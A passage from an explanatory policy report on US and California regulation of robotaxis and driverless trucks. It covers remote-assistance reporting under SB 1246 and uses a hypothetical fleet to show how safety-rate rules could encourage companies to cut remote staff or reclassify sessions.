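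Markey had already introduced another bill, the AV Safety Data Act, in January. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), it would make NHTSA require reports of miles travelled, unplanned stoppages and injuries. Those figures would help outsiders calculate the whole-operation rate and how often vehicles stop unexpectedly, but would not show how many dangerous events people prevented.

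Two other federal bills deal with the dangers of stopping. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) describes a July proposal by Representative Kevin Mullin for national standards to keep automated vehicles from impeding emergency operations. CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks* describes a bill that covers systems that alert nearby road users, for example with bright lights, when a driverless truck enters a minimal risk condition.

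California has gone furthest. Its Department of Motor Vehicles finalised regulations on April 28, 2026. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) describes them as imposing a more rigorous framework for permits, safety cases, reporting and enforcement. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that remote drivers and assistants must meet licensing and training requirements. Companies must report more about system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and mileage. The department can also restrict a fleet's size, speed or location, so it could respond if a company added cars faster than it added staff.

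The regulations also require manufacturers to start by testing with a safety driver, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The results of those tests will therefore measure the driver and the software together.

California also has a new statute, State Senator Dave Cortese's SB 1246, which became law on September 30 (CalMatters, *SB 1246*, 2026). It takes effect in July 2028, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It will require companies to let emergency officials move or shut down a vehicle remotely, to send a technician when officials ask for one, and to report response times to the state every quarter.

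An earlier draft came closer to separate reporting. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) describes the March version, which would have made companies submit monthly counts of incidents in which remote staff or technicians exercised control, and had state agencies publish them. It also required at least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles. Neither provision appears in the summary of the amended bill in the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), published for a July hearing. The response times in the final law could give some information about *t*, the share of requests answered in time, but none about how often the software fails to ask or how often the answers are wrong.

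The new law may require remote drivers, but not remote assistants, to be in the United States. The March draft covered both, but SFCTA's summary of the final law mentions only remote drivers. The amended bill defined the two roles separately. If the law kept those definitions, Waymo's agents in the Philippines could fall outside the requirement because they answer questions and don't steer.

The law's fines are closer to Koopman's rule. A company can owe up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks an ambulance, fire engine or police car for more than 30 minutes after officials request a technician. SFCTA describes no exception for when a remote worker made the mistake.

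Texas has also tightened its rules to require licensing and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Congress could override some of these rules. The version of the federal SELF DRIVE Act that California's Senate Judiciary Committee examined in April would have pre-empted all state and local laws on automated vehicles, though the committee called its passage speculative.

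### Whether strict rules would drive useful help away

Companies might respond to strict rules by hiding human help or cutting it back. This prediction is based on incentives rather than documented cases, but the incentives are worrying, particularly under the no-credit rule.

Suppose the invented company improves its software until f is 3.95. With the staff in place, the no-credit rule gives a rate of 3.95 + 0.1, or 4.05, and the fleet narrowly fails. If the company dismisses the staff, its rate under the rule drops to 3.95 and the fleet passes. But the true rate with the staff was about 1.2, so the company would get its permit by making the service more than three times as dangerous.

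Ignoring the harm that staff cause would remove this incentive to cut staff, but it would also leave real injuries out of the safety figure. A stuck robotaxi earns nothing, so companies also have a commercial reason to keep some remote help, and they seem more likely to reduce staffing than to eliminate it.

Publishing raw counts of human help creates a different temptation, to make the software ask for help less often. If q fell from 0.80 to 0.50 in the original fleet, the published count would fall and the cars would look more autonomous, but the whole-operation rate would rise from 2.88 to about 5.6. The industry guidance that Koopman discusses separates remote assistance from remote monitoring, dispatching and customer support, so a company could also try to move awkward sessions into a category it doesn't have to report.

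A fixed staffing ratio is harder to evade, but it doesn't account for the quality of the software. One assistant for every three cars would require Waymo to have about 1,000 on duty instead of 70, even if the software never needed help. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* called the draft's mandates arbitrary and objected to identical requirements for remote drivers and assistants, despite their very different tasks. The second objection is fair on staffing, because a remote driver can control only one car at a time, while an on-call assistant can help many in turn.

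Separate reporting allows a rule that is harder to game, because the regulator can set two limits, such as a whole-operation rate of 4 or lower and an automation-alone rate of 12 or lower. The invented fleet would pass both. If the company dismissed its staff, the whole-operation rate would rise to 10 and the fleet would fail the first limit. If it relied on excellent staff to compensate for very poor software, it would fail the second. A company could still skew its estimate of f, but crash reports would make it much harder to hide the effect of withdrawing help. Koopman's liability rule would add a financial reason to keep the staff, because a company that dismissed them would be liable for 10 dangerous events per million miles instead of 2.88.
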